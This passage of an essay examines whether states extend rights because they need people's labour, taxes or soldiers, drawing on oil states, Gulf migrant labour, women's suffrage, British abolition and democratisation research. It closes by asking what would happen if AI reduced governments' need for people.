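Oil discoveries offer another way to separate cause from effect, because a government can decide where to look for oil but not where it is. Kevin Tsui used them in *More Oil, Less Democracy?* (2010) to estimate that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. Hardly any country has that much oil, and if the effect is proportional to the amount, finding 1 billion barrels would lower the level by only about 0.2 points.

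A dictatorship can also fall to another dictator. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes separated such takeovers from democratisation and compared each country with itself over time. They found that oil helped dictatorships survive mainly by reducing the risk that rival autocrats would overthrow them. Oil was also associated with higher military spending, which may have kept officers content. Andersen and Ross, however, think the wider research shows that oil does stop dictatorships from becoming democracies, though on average it does not harm existing democracies.

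Both findings suggest that oil helps dictators stay in office, but they have different implications for the dependence claim. If oil stops people from demanding democracy, this could be because the government no longer needs their taxes. If oil mainly prevents coups, it works by keeping generals and other powerful people loyal, and ordinary taxpayers may play little part.

Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that researchers have mistaken this region's history for a general rule. Most oil producers in Latin America became democratic after the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico both democratised around the end of the century after long periods of authoritarian rule. Smith and Waldner also find signs that oil helped some new democracies survive. Ross had already found some sign that the region mattered.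 In his first study, the estimated effect of oil fell by 60 per cent when he allowed for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula.

Smith and Waldner also think the Gulf's small monarchies distort the comparison. Arabia once had many small principalities, and several of those without oil became parts of Saudi Arabia or Yemen. Qatar and Kuwait remained independent with the help of British protection and, later, oil money. A list of today's countries therefore includes small Arabian monarchies that had oil but leaves out similar ones without it. When they correct for this, Smith and Waldner find no evidence of a curse. Their argument weakens the general rule, but oil may still have helped keep the Gulf's ruling families in power.

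### Health, schools and income in five countries

A government can deny its citizens power and still look after them. In *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) state that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

In some oil states, most citizens are not poor. A United Nations regional commission estimated that about 14 per cent of Saudi citizens and 10 per cent of Omani citizens were poor in 2021, using poverty lines set well above bare survival. Poverty was far more widespread in Venezuela, where a survey by Venezuelan universities that year found about three quarters of the population in extreme poverty. But this followed the collapse of the country's oil industry and economy. In the 1970s, when oil already paid for much of the government, Venezuela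 was one of the richest countries in Latin America.

The figures below compare five countries that have earned a lot from oil or, in Botswana's case, diamonds. They are rounded from United Nations and World Bank estimates for 2022 to 2024.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Adults' average years of school | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | $87,000 | 83 | 13 | 2 |
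| Saudi Arabia | $35,000 | 79 | 11–12 | 6 |
| Oman | $20,000 | 80 | 12 | 10 |
| Botswana | $7,700 | 69 | 10 | 40 |
| Equatorial Guinea | $6,700 | 64 | 8 | 70 |

The Saudi and Omani averages include millions of migrants, so they are only a rough guide to how citizens live, but they are far above the level of abject poverty. Equatorial Guinea fits Irwin and colleagues' description much better. Oil made it one of Africa's richest countries, with an income per person of about $20,000 in 2008. But much of the money went to people close to President Teodoro Obiang, who has ruled since a coup in 1979. In 2017 a French court convicted his son, the vice-president, of embezzlement.

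Norway and Botswana both had elected governments before they had much resource money. Norway puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth around $2 trillion and aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year. It also still taxes its people heavily, so it never became a rentier state in Mahdavy's sense. Botswana became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first big diamond deposit the next year. Diamonds have often supplied about a third of government revenue. Botswana has held regular elections throughout, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and handed over power. The country has high unemployment and great inequality. An HIV epidemic once cut life expectancy to around 50, but in 2002 Botswana began to offer free treatment.

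Masi and colleagues found a similar contrast in taxation across 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Governments with more income from resources concentrated in a few places, such as oil fields and mines, tended to have weaker tax systems, except where parliaments, courts or other bodies could limit the executive. Such limits may explain much of the difference between Botswana and Equatorial Guinea. They don't explain why Saudi Arabia and Oman did so much better than Equatorial Guinea, since the Saudi and Omani monarchs face few formal limits.

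Oman's history suggests that rebellion affected how the state spent its oil money. The country began exporting oil in 1967, but Sultan Said bin Taimur spent little of the revenue on his people, and in 1970 Oman had just three modern schools. Rebels controlled much of the southern region of Dhofar. In July 1970, with British help, the sultan's son Qaboos overthrew him. Qaboos fought the rebels and built schools, clinics and roads. About one child in five died before the age of five at the time, compared with about one in a hundred now. Oil revenue paid for the change, but the government had been receiving it for three years before it began to spend it this way. The timing fits the idea that rulers do more for citizens when they face a threat, though Qaboos also seems to have wanted a modern country, and he went on building long after the rebels had lost.

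### What Gulf governments give their citizens

Citizens of the richest Gulf states receive free or nearly free schooling and health care, cheap electricity and water, help with housing, and generous pensions, and they pay no tax on their wages. About four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the government, often in jobs it created mainly to give them an income. If governments looked after people only because they needed their work and taxes, we would expect Gulf citizens to be among the worst-treated people in the world.

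Gulf rulers may need citizens in other ways. They rely on citizens to staff the police, the army and the civil service, and the UAE introduced conscription for men in 2014. Citizens are also few enough for a rich government to pay generously. Qatar, one of the world's largest exporters of natural gas, has fewer than 400,000. Rulers may also fear revolt, or feel bound by family and tribal ties. Nobody has separated these motives well.

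Gulf oil states give their citizens much more money than political power. Kuwait is a partial exception. In 1962, a year after independence, it adopted a constitution with an elected parliament that could question ministers and block laws. Herb argues in *The Wages of Oil* (2014) that Iraq's claim to Kuwait had made the ruler want his people's support, which is closer to needing soldiers than to needing taxes. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Later that year Qatar abandoned elections to its advisory council, after holding them only once. Citizens of both countries lost political power but kept their main benefits, including free schools and hospitals.

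These benefits are not guaranteed either. The Saudi government cut public employees' allowances in 2016, when oil was cheap, and restored them the next year after complaints. Citizens who had no vote could therefore still get benefits restored, but they had no legal way to insist on it.

Saudi Arabia wants more of its citizens to do paid work because it expects oil to provide less of its income. Women's participation in the labour force roughly doubled between 2017 and the early 2020s, to about a third. The government ended its ban on women driving in June 2018, partly to help them get to work, but in the weeks before, it arrested several of the women who had campaigned against the ban. The state's greater need for women's work gave them more freedom in daily life but no more right to make political demands.

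### The people who do the work

Migrants make up about two fifths of the population in Saudi Arabia and nearly nine tenths in Qatar and the UAE. Most come from South and South-East Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and they do most of the private sector's work, including nearly all of the building and cleaning. The Gulf economies depend on them, but migrants cannot vote, few can ever become citizens, and most have to leave when their jobs end.

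Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay depends on an employer. In its strictest form, workers could not change jobs or go home without their employer's permission, and employers could have workers who left their jobs arrested for absconding. Many employers also kept workers' passports, although this was usually illegal. Qatar let most workers change jobs freely from 2020 and introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, in 2021. It had needed construction workers just as badly before then, but the reforms followed years of criticism over its preparations for the 2022 football World Cup and a formal complaint at the International Labour Organization.

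Migrants fully meet the first of the four conditions for leverage but mostly fail the others. Most Gulf states ban or tightly restrict strikes and independent unions. Governments can easily deport workers, and employers can usually hire replacements from abroad. In August 2022, dozens of workers blocked a road in Doha, Qatar's capital, to demand months of unpaid wages. The government said it would pay the wages, but it also deported some of the protesters.

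The treatment of citizens and migrants in the Gulf is thus nearly the opposite of what a simple version of the dependence claim predicts. Citizens, whose work the economy could most easily do without, receive the most from the government, while the migrants it depends on receive wages and few rights. Many migrants still choose to come because they can earn several times what they would at home. Their need for the money also makes it harder for them to refuse bad treatment.

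A migrant's own government can occasionally refuse to supply workers. In February 2018 the Philippines stopped its citizens from taking new jobs in Kuwait, after the police there found the body of a Filipina maid, Joanna Demafelis, in a freezer. Within three months Kuwait signed an agreement that let Filipino domestic workers keep their passports and phones. In 2023, after another murder, the Philippines again stopped sending new maids. This time Kuwait responded by refusing new visas to all Filipinos, and it kept that ban in place for more than a year.

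## Ideas, norms and imitation as rival explanations for the spread of rights

Qatar eased its rules on migrant workers after years of foreign criticism, although its need for builders had not grown. Outside pressure is one of several explanations for the spread of rights that don't depend on a government needing anyone's work, taxes or military service. People may come to believe that excluding a group is wrong. Countries may copy one another or give way to stronger ones. Rulers may also lose power through their own mistakes.

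These explanations lead to predictions that the dependence claim doesn't. If beliefs matter, governments should sometimes grant rights to people they don't need, or when doing so hurts their own interests. If countries copy or pressure one another, reforms should come in waves across countries with very different economies and armies. If rulers blunder, democracy should often arrive while they are trying to prevent it.

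### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is a good test because states have always depended on women, who farmed, worked in mills, paid taxes and raised future soldiers. That dependence did not suddenly grow around 1900, and states rarely conscripted women. Yet no woman anywhere could vote for a national parliament at the start of 1893, and by 1963 almost all women could (Oxford University Press, 2019).

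In some of these countries the vote meant little. The People's Republic of China gave women the vote in 1949 but has never let its citizens choose the government in an election. Imitation can explain this better than bargaining, because a government can copy the form of a right without giving anyone power.

Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997), in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. They found that politics and organisations within each country mattered less as the century went on, while international links mattered more. Votes for women became a standard part of being a nation-state. Paxton, Hughes and Green, in *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003*, used data on more than 150 countries and also found that growing global pressure helps explain women's suffrage.

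Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, reports that since 1950 every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. New states differed widely in how much they relied on women's paid work, so that reliance can't easily explain why they all adopted equal suffrage. But by Teele's count, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed women's suffrage in 28 per cent of countries.

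The most common path, in about 44 per cent of countries, was for some men to vote first and women later. Teele argues that in these countries politicians supported reform when they faced close competition and expected women to vote for them. For example, a party might have the support of 48 per cent of men and expect 55 per cent of women to vote for it. If women get the vote and as many women as men turn out, its share rises to 51.5 per cent and it wins. A party that already has 60 per cent of men's votes lacks this reason to extend the vote, and its rivals may be too weak to do so.

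Women's movements helped win the vote by putting it on the agenda and showing parties how women might vote. Québec's Liberals, for example, came to support women's suffrage around the election of 1939, which they hoped to win with women's votes. In 32 countries for which Teele had data, leaders of the left, centre and right were about equally likely to be in office when women won the vote. Conservatives often insisted on limits that favoured them. Norway first gave women the vote in 1907, but only those with property. In *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, DuBois describes a view among historians that politicians used women's votes to strengthen the middle classes against workers.

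The effect of the suffrage movements is harder to judge. The countries with the largest movements were among the first to give women the vote, but Turkey did so without a mass campaign, and nobody has good figures on the size of movements across countries.

Teele argues that politicians need women for their votes rather than their work, and only where other people can already vote a party out of office.

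### Did war work win women the vote?

Many people have believed that women earned the vote through their work in the First World War. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, Britain has been the main example, and feminist historians object that this explanation belittles the campaigns before 1914.

Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that twentieth-century countries that fought external wars were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards, after accounting for other common explanations. But as Teele notes, European countries and the Second World War account for much of this link. Many of those countries also lost the war, were occupied or wrote new constitutions. *War, revolution, and the expansion of women's political representation* stresses the collapse of empires and the creation of new states after both world wars. A new constitution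 lets people change the voting rules whether or not women contributed to the war effort.

| Country | Women first voted nationally under a law of | Connection with a world war |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1893 | None |
| Norway | 1907 | None |
| Denmark | 1915 | Neutral at the time |
| Britain | 1918 | Women did war work on a large scale |
| France | 1944 | Women did similar work in 1914–18 without winning the vote |
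| Switzerland | 1971 | Neutral in both wars |

The case that war work won women the vote is strongest in Britain. The Conversation's *British women would have waited far longer for the vote* explains that the Conservative politician Sir Edward Carson reopened the whole question of who should vote by demanding votes for soldiers whom the residence rule shut out. Members of Parliament then repeatedly cited women's war work to explain why they had changed their minds. Yet the Act of 1918 gave the vote only to women over 30, most of whom also had to meet a property test themselves or through their husbands. It left out most of the young women who had worked in the munitions factories. War work may have mattered more because it gave politicians a respectable reason to change sides than because women could threaten to withhold it.

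France had also needed women's work. Its lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922. This was partly because anticlerical senators feared that women would vote as their priests told them, which is the kind of electoral calculation Teele describes.

New Zealand was at peace in 1893, when campaigners led by Kate Sheppard collected nearly 32,000 signatures for women's suffrage, from almost a quarter of the colony's adult European women. OER Project's *A World Tour of Women's Suffrage* credits Sheppard with much of the success. The premier, Richard Seddon, wanted the upper house to defeat the suffrage bill and pressed a member of his own party to change his vote. His interference so annoyed two opponents of women's suffrage that they voted for the bill, which passed by 20 votes to 18.

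The need for women settlers may have helped women win the vote in the American West. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, when it had about six adult men for every woman, and some supporters hoped the law would attract more women.

Swiss men had voted in national elections since 1848, and women could join them only if the men approved it in a referendum. No party could therefore enfranchise women to win the next election. Two thirds of voters rejected women's suffrage in 1959, but the same share approved it in 1971. Employers were short of workers in those years, but they recruited many from Italy and Spain. Foreign example seems to have mattered more than the need for workers. In 1968 the government proposed to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's political rights, and the next year thousands of people marched on the capital in protest.

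### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Giving women the vote cost governments little money. Ending the Atlantic slave trade was a harder test of whether people will act on principle, because Britain profited from the trade more than any other country. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law to free the slaves in the West Indies. Until 1867 Britain also used warships, bribes and threats to make other countries stop trading slaves.

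Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. By comparison, they put rich countries' development aid between 1975 and 1996 at 0.23 per cent of national income, excluding aid that had to be spent on the donor's own goods.

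| Source of loss | Yearly average, share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

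These items add up to 1.95 per cent, a little more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give. Most of the cost was business Britain lost rather than government spending. The real loss was smaller to the extent that merchants found other uses for their ships and capital.

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery had helped pay for Britain's industrial revolution. He thought Britain turned against slavery for economic reasons, once West Indian sugar was in decline and its protected market stood in the way of industrialists who wanted free trade. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that the larger question was whether moral convictions could ever take precedence over material interests.

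Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that slavery was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. The decline came after the ban, when British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in 35 years while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape regard Williams's account of the decline as discredited. It fits the 1833 law abolishing slavery better than the 1807 ban, since the islands were losing ground by 1833. Williams's separate claim about the industrial revolution has gained new support among economic historians.

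The abolition campaign's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They knew abolition would be expensive. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, enough to require an estimated 4 per cent rise in taxes for ten years.

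Kaufmann and Pape don't attribute Britain's campaign against slavery to simple concern for Africans. Many Dissenters believed that God would punish Britain for slavery. They also saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt power that barred Dissenters from universities and public offices. Fear of revolt also played a part in emancipation. Enslaved people in Jamaica rose in 1831, and the next year the abolitionist Thomas Buxton warned the Commons of civil war in the colonies. But the revolt in Jamaica can't explain why the Royal Navy was still chasing Brazilian slave ships in 1850.

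Some of the voters who objected to slavery had considerable leverage over Parliament, although enslaved Africans themselves had almost none. After 1832 Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. Between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 percentage points apart in a national election, and sometimes only 4, so either could lose power by offending Dissenters. In 1841 a government fell after it tried to end the higher duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves.

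### Neighbours, great powers and failed imitation

British abolitionists got little help from abroad, and their French connections harmed them after the Revolution of 1789. Democracy seems to have spread between countries much more readily. Kristian Gleditsch and Michael Ward report in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization* (2006) that since 1815 a country has had about a 75 per cent chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were democracies, and about 14 per cent if most were not.

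Neighbours often have similar incomes and histories, so these figures alone don't show that they influenced one another. Gleditsch and Ward also found that, after accounting for income and other differences, dictatorships were more likely to become democracies when their neighbours were democratic or had recently changed. Still, a shared shock such as a slump or a war can cause changes that look like imitation.

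In *Aftershocks* (2017), Seva Gunitsky traces many waves of reform to sudden shifts of power among the strongest states. He argues that a rising great power can impose its form of government by force, reward countries that adopt it, or attract imitators by its success. Democracy spread after the democracies won each world war, and again when the Soviet Union collapsed. Imitation worked against democracy in the 1930s, when the Depression discredited the democracies and many countries looked to fascist Germany or communist Russia as models instead.

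The two world wars are poor evidence for choosing between Gunitsky's argument and the dependence claim, because governments also needed millions of soldiers and workers during them. The Soviet collapse is a better test because Czechoslovakia's government did not need its workers any more in December 1989 than in January, but it could no longer count on Soviet tanks. Gunitsky also argues that many reforms fail once the pressure that produced them fades, which helps explain why so many of the new democracies of 1919 had disappeared by 1939.

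According to Kurt Weyland's research, summarised in *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020), the overthrow of France's King Louis-Philippe in 1848 led people in countries very unlike France to take to the streets expecting the same result. Their governments crushed them. Weyland sees a similar pattern in the Arab Spring. After protesters drove out Tunisia's president in January 2011, people rose against governments in Egypt, Libya, Syria, Yemen and Bahrain, but only Tunisia became a democracy for more than a short time, and its president suspended parliament in 2021. Foreign examples seem to better explain when people demand rights than whether they get them.

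### Democracy by mistake

To study rulers' errors, Treisman examined 270 cases of democratisation since 1800, using eight definitions of democracy. He compared each case with the main theories of why rulers might choose to share power, and looked for mistakes, meaning choices that left the ruler worse off than another available choice would have.

| | Average share of cases |
|---|---|
| At least one mistake by those in power probably contributed | 74% |
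| At least one of five theories of deliberate choice probably fits | 29% |
| Rulers shared power to motivate people to fight | 5% |
| Rulers shared power to commit to redistribution and prevent a revolution | 5% |

The first two rows overlap, because a ruler can blunder and then strike a bargain. In 1848 France's Louis-Philippe rejected a plea to add 50,000 or 100,000 voters, and lost his throne. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he thought Britain would not fight, and the defeat ended military rule. Mikhail Gorbachev meant his reforms to strengthen Soviet socialism, but they helped bring it down.

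Bargains with soldiers explain few of the cases in Treisman's count, even though between 23 and 45 per cent of them, depending on the definition, occurred around a war or a serious threat of one. War more often brought democracy by discrediting the losers or letting the winners impose it. But Treisman counted changes of regime, so his results don't directly contradict studies that link conscription to wider male suffrage within existing regimes. He left out women's suffrage because he thought it probably had different causes.

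Mistakes are easy to find in hindsight, and Treisman did most of the classifying himself, although an assistant who independently checked 14 cases largely agreed with him. He also studied only cases in which democracy arrived, so he can't tell us how often rulers made similar mistakes and stayed in power.

A ruler's mistake also leads to change only if someone takes advantage of it. Mass mobilisation appears in historical accounts of at least three quarters of Treisman's cases. In 19 to 30 per cent, the ruler had needlessly alienated the army or security services. These rulers depended on their soldiers and officers but misjudged how far they could rely on them. Mistakes often explain when a change happened better than why so many people were ready to push for it.

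### Did ideas win only where interests allowed?

A defender of the dependence claim could accept all this and reply that ideas spread only where powerful interests let them. The history of abolition partly supports this reply. British and American abolitionists exchanged books, letters and visitors, and used many of the same arguments. But American slaveholders had far more wealth and political power than Britain's West Indian planters, and it took a civil war to defeat them. British conservatives found it easier to give up the slave trade than to share power at home.

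Even Britain's opposition to slavery had limits. In 1846 Parliament removed the extra duties on foreign sugar, which had been costing consumers at least £5 million a year. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 enslaved people a year from West Africa.

The reply goes too far if it means that interests decided the outcome. Britain had the largest slave trade, so on economic grounds it should have been among the last countries to give it up. Interests can also leave several choices open, since a party may want more voters without knowing whom to enfranchise. *Redefining the Nation* argues that ideas about who belongs to the political community help settle such questions, and discusses the Victorian ideal of the "respectable and independent" working man.

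Researchers could separate ideas from interests by comparing politicians whose districts stood to lose equally from a reform but whose voters held different beliefs. Parliamentary votes on slavery allow a comparison close to this. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that Gwee and Tan studied attempts to end the navy's patrols off West Africa and found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for keeping them. Members' stated principles may partly reflect what their voters wanted, but those voters were paying for the patrols.

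Another test is whether rights last when a government needs a group less but beliefs about the group do not change back. British employers dismissed hundreds of thousands of women from war work in 1918 and 1919. Parliament did not take the vote away from women, and in 1928 a Conservative government gave it to them on the same terms as men. By then, though, millions of women over 30 were already voting, and each party had to consider how they would vote next.

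## What the historical patterns predict if AI replaces soldiers, workers and taxpayers

British women kept the vote after the munitions factories dismissed them, but the government still needed their taxes, and employers still needed them as typists, weavers and servants. The situation would be new if AI reduced a state's need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers at once.

### Beyond the range of the evidence

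No past state came close to needing nobody. Even Bahrain's rulers, who avoided relying on most of their own citizens, needed foreign soldiers and police, and these forces could also refuse orders.

History contains many cases of rulers coming to need fewer people's cooperation, but none of a ruler coming to need nobody's. Even if the earlier reductions did little harm, that would not show that the last one is safe. If a ruler who needed the cooperation of 50 people in every 100 comes to need only 10, those 10 still have parents, friends and neighbours among the other 90, and may refuse to shoot them. That protection disappears if the ruler needs nobody.

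Predictions based on these patterns could also be too pessimistic. AI might make a country so rich that its rulers could look after everyone at very little cost to themselves, and few past rulers were in that position.

### Soldiers and workers

Of the four conditions for leverage, AI would most directly affect the last, that no substitute is at hand.

Armies have started to replace soldiers with machines, but only for some tasks. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with drones and ground robots instead of infantry, though people steered the machines remotely. In 2023 the United States set out to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, but it missed that target. Ukraine still has a very large army, and Germany is trying to recruit enough soldiers to build one.

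AI's use in policing may matter more for people's rights than its use in war. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, as some did in Russia in 1917. A machine would obey whoever controlled it, which could be the ruler, the engineers who maintain it or the company that supplies it. The engineers or the company could turn on the ruler, as the mamluks did in Egypt, but that would do little for everyone else.

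AI could also make rebels more dangerous. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, notes a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups other than governments within two decades. Governments might then still have reason to keep people content, but people would also face gangs and terrorists with the same weapons.

Employers still need people. DevelopmentAid's *OECD job markets stay strong as real wages lag behind* quotes the head of the OECD as saying that employment is at record highs and unemployment near historic lows, though workers' purchasing power is not keeping up. These averages can hide losses in particular occupations or age groups. They are also weak evidence of what will happen if AI becomes able to do most jobs from start to finish.

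Even then, a few workers might have great leverage. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential. If machines did four fifths of the tasks and people stopped doing the rest, production would stop. Iran's oil workers had this kind of leverage in 1978. But such workers could settle for high pay for themselves, and the government would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

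History also suggests that one benefit of needing fewer workers is less coercion. Landlords and governments often used force because they badly needed labour, so they should have less reason to tie people to jobs that machines can do. Southern planters resisted civil rights less once machines picked their cotton, though many of the pickers lost their livelihoods.

### A budget with fewer wages

Most employees can't refuse to pay income tax, because employers deduct it before paying them. Their importance as taxpayers therefore depends on whether they have wages to tax.

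Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other capital. The government taxes wages at 35 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent. Automation then reduces workers' share of income to 20 per cent.

| | Before automation | After, with the same output | After, with twice the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 40 |
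| Capital income | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Tax from wages | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Total revenue | 29 | 23 | 46 |
| Wages' share of revenue | 72% | 30% | 30% |

If output stays the same, the government loses about a fifth of its revenue, which it could recover by raising the tax on capital to 27.5 per cent. If output doubles, the government has far more money than before, even though total wages fall by a third. In both cases it depends much less on workers for its revenue and much more on owners of capital.

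The example's tax rate on wages is realistic. According to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026), taxes and social security contributions took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing a single, childless worker on an average wage in 2025. But the example leaves out taxes on spending and property, so it exaggerates how much governments rely on wages.

According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), personal income tax supplied an average of 23.7 per cent of tax revenue in 2023, social security contributions 25.5 per cent, taxes on goods and services about 31 per cent, and corporate income tax 11.9 per cent. Wages were the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries for which the OECD could separate the sources, and supplied between 60 and 80 per cent of it in about half of them. If the typical figure is 70 per cent, taxes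 and contributions on wages make up roughly two fifths of all tax revenue. Workers also pay much of the tax on goods and services, but a government could collect that tax from anyone with money to spend.

The share of income tax that comes from wages was already falling before the recent advances in AI. The OECD reports that it fell in most of these countries between 2011 and 2023, while the shares from capital and self-employment rose. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) says that labour income is the main source of funding for social protection in most countries, and warns that ageing populations and possibly automation are putting pressure on it.

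Bastani and colleagues estimate what a moderate amount of automation would do to public finances in the European Union. They start from a budget identity, which in words is

*deficit* = *S* − *aL* − *b*(1 − *L*) − *c*(1 − *S*) − *other net revenue*.

Here *S* is spending on public services and *L* is wages, both as shares of the economy, while *a*, *b* and *c* are the tax rates on wages, capital income and private consumption. If one percentage point of the economy shifts from wages to capital income and nothing else changes, the deficit rises by *a* − *b* percentage points, or 0.15 points with the rates in the example above.

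In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. If the government expands health care, education and other services as fast as people want, the deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of the economy, because tax revenue grows more slowly than output. If it provides only the same services, the deficit falls by 1.5 per cent. People would want 11.3 per cent more services, but the government could expand them by only 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit.

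In the model, everyone who loses a task finds other work, and wages rise in the main scenario, so the change is much smaller than the end of paid work. Even so, the model shows that governments can become richer and still face unpleasant choices. A government could let people on benefits fall behind. If benefits rise only with prices or wages, they shrink as a share of the economy, which saves more than enough to close the gap. How far a government can do this depends on whether recipients can punish it.

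### How AI income differs from oil income

Drago and Laine compare AI to oil, but most oil-producing governments own or control their oil, while private companies own the leading AI systems. A government would have to tax these companies or take them over. If it taxed them, Bates and Lien's model suggests that the companies would get a say in policy, as merchants once did, but ordinary citizens would not.

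*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores a scenario in which AI companies based mainly in the United States and China come to control a large part of the world economy. Most other countries would then resemble oil importers more than oil exporters. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own all the extra capital that automation requires, European deficits rise even when governments do not expand services. Such governments would have less money for their citizens, but they would also lack the independent income that lets an oil monarch ignore his subjects.

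Oil is also hard to move. Norway takes 78 per cent of oil companies' profits, and corporate income tax supplies 28.8 per cent of its tax revenue, according to the OECD. Ireland gets 21.5 per cent from the same tax, but relies heavily on American technology and drug companies that could report their profits elsewhere. When the European Commission ordered Ireland in 2016 to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government went to court to avoid taking the money, and lost in 2024. AI income resembles both countries' tax bases, because a company can't move a data centre once it has built it but can move its software and profits.

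It is unclear whether democracy would fare better if AI profits were easy or hard to move. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argues that rich people fear democracy less when they can move their wealth out of voters' reach. If AI profits are easy to move, owners may tolerate elections, but governments will struggle to tax them. Governments can tax profits that are hard to move, but this gives owners more reason to try to control the government. Albertus found no clear sign of this among landowners.

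Holmes argues in *The AI curse* that an automated economy could sell to foreigners, governments and people living on state payments. Holmes is replying to people who hope that AI companies will always need customers, as Henry Ford needed people who could afford cars. Companies could also sell to one another and to the rich. Montgomery's bus passengers had leverage because the company needed the fares they paid from their own wages. Customers have much less to withhold when their money comes from the government, which raised it by taxing the same companies.

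Competition could make the comparison with oil misleading. Oil earns large rents because cheap oil fields are scarce. If many companies can build similar AI systems, they will have to cut prices, and much of the gain will go to the people and businesses that use AI. Carvalho accepts that his scenario depends on how hard and expensive it is to catch up with the leading systems.

For now, AI companies also need land, water, electricity and planning permission. Holmes sees this as one of the last forms of leverage local people have, and cites a March 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their own area. A national government could remove that leverage by overriding local planning rules or forcing people to sell their land.

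### Do rights outlast the need for people?

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can do well after others stop needing their work. Since 2011, Britain has had a rule that normally raises the state pension in line with prices, wages or 2.5 per cent, whichever is highest. The same governments froze most working-age benefits from 2016 to 2020, although many recipients had jobs. If the need for workers decided who got help, working-age people should have fared better than pensioners. Pensioners voted in greater numbers, many people thought they had earned their pensions, and nearly everyone hopes to reach old age.

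Pensioners also pay tax. According to the OECD, pensions and benefits supply 29.6 per cent of income tax revenue in Italy and 25 per cent in Denmark. This gives pensioners less leverage than it seems to, because the government doesn't need them for the money. If it pays someone a pension of 100 and collects 20 back in tax, it would save 80 by paying nothing. People who lived on payments from AI revenue would be in the same position.

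Votes protect pensioners because governments that lose elections usually leave office. If a president refuses to go, soldiers, police and officials have to decide whether to keep obeying him. Pensioners have never relied on their votes in a country where machines did those jobs, so we can't tell from their success whether votes alone would be enough.

Voters have lost the franchise before, but usually not because the state stopped needing them. New Jersey let women with enough property vote from 1776, then took the vote away from them and from Black men in 1807. Pennsylvania restricted the vote to white men in 1838, and France disenfranchised many voters in 1850. The American South excluded most Black men while planters still wanted their labour. These groups had too few allies to keep the vote when their opponents controlled the government. Being needed did not save them, which weakens the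 argument that people keep their rights because of their work. These cases are also weak evidence of what would happen to people whom nobody needed.

Carvalho mentions a closer parallel in Japan's samurai, a hereditary warrior class that had received regular payments from their lords and later from the national government. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, and peasants with modern rifles soon proved a match for the best swordsmen. In 1876 the government banned most samurai from wearing swords in public and replaced their payments with government bonds, which were worth much less to many of them. Some rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

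The samurai lost their privileges within a few years of losing their military purpose, much as the dependence claim predicts. But they got some compensation, and many found work as officials, police officers and teachers because the new state needed educated people. People whom AI replaced might have no similar jobs to move into. The samurai were also a minority, and a government can abolish a minority's privileges more easily than rights that everyone has.

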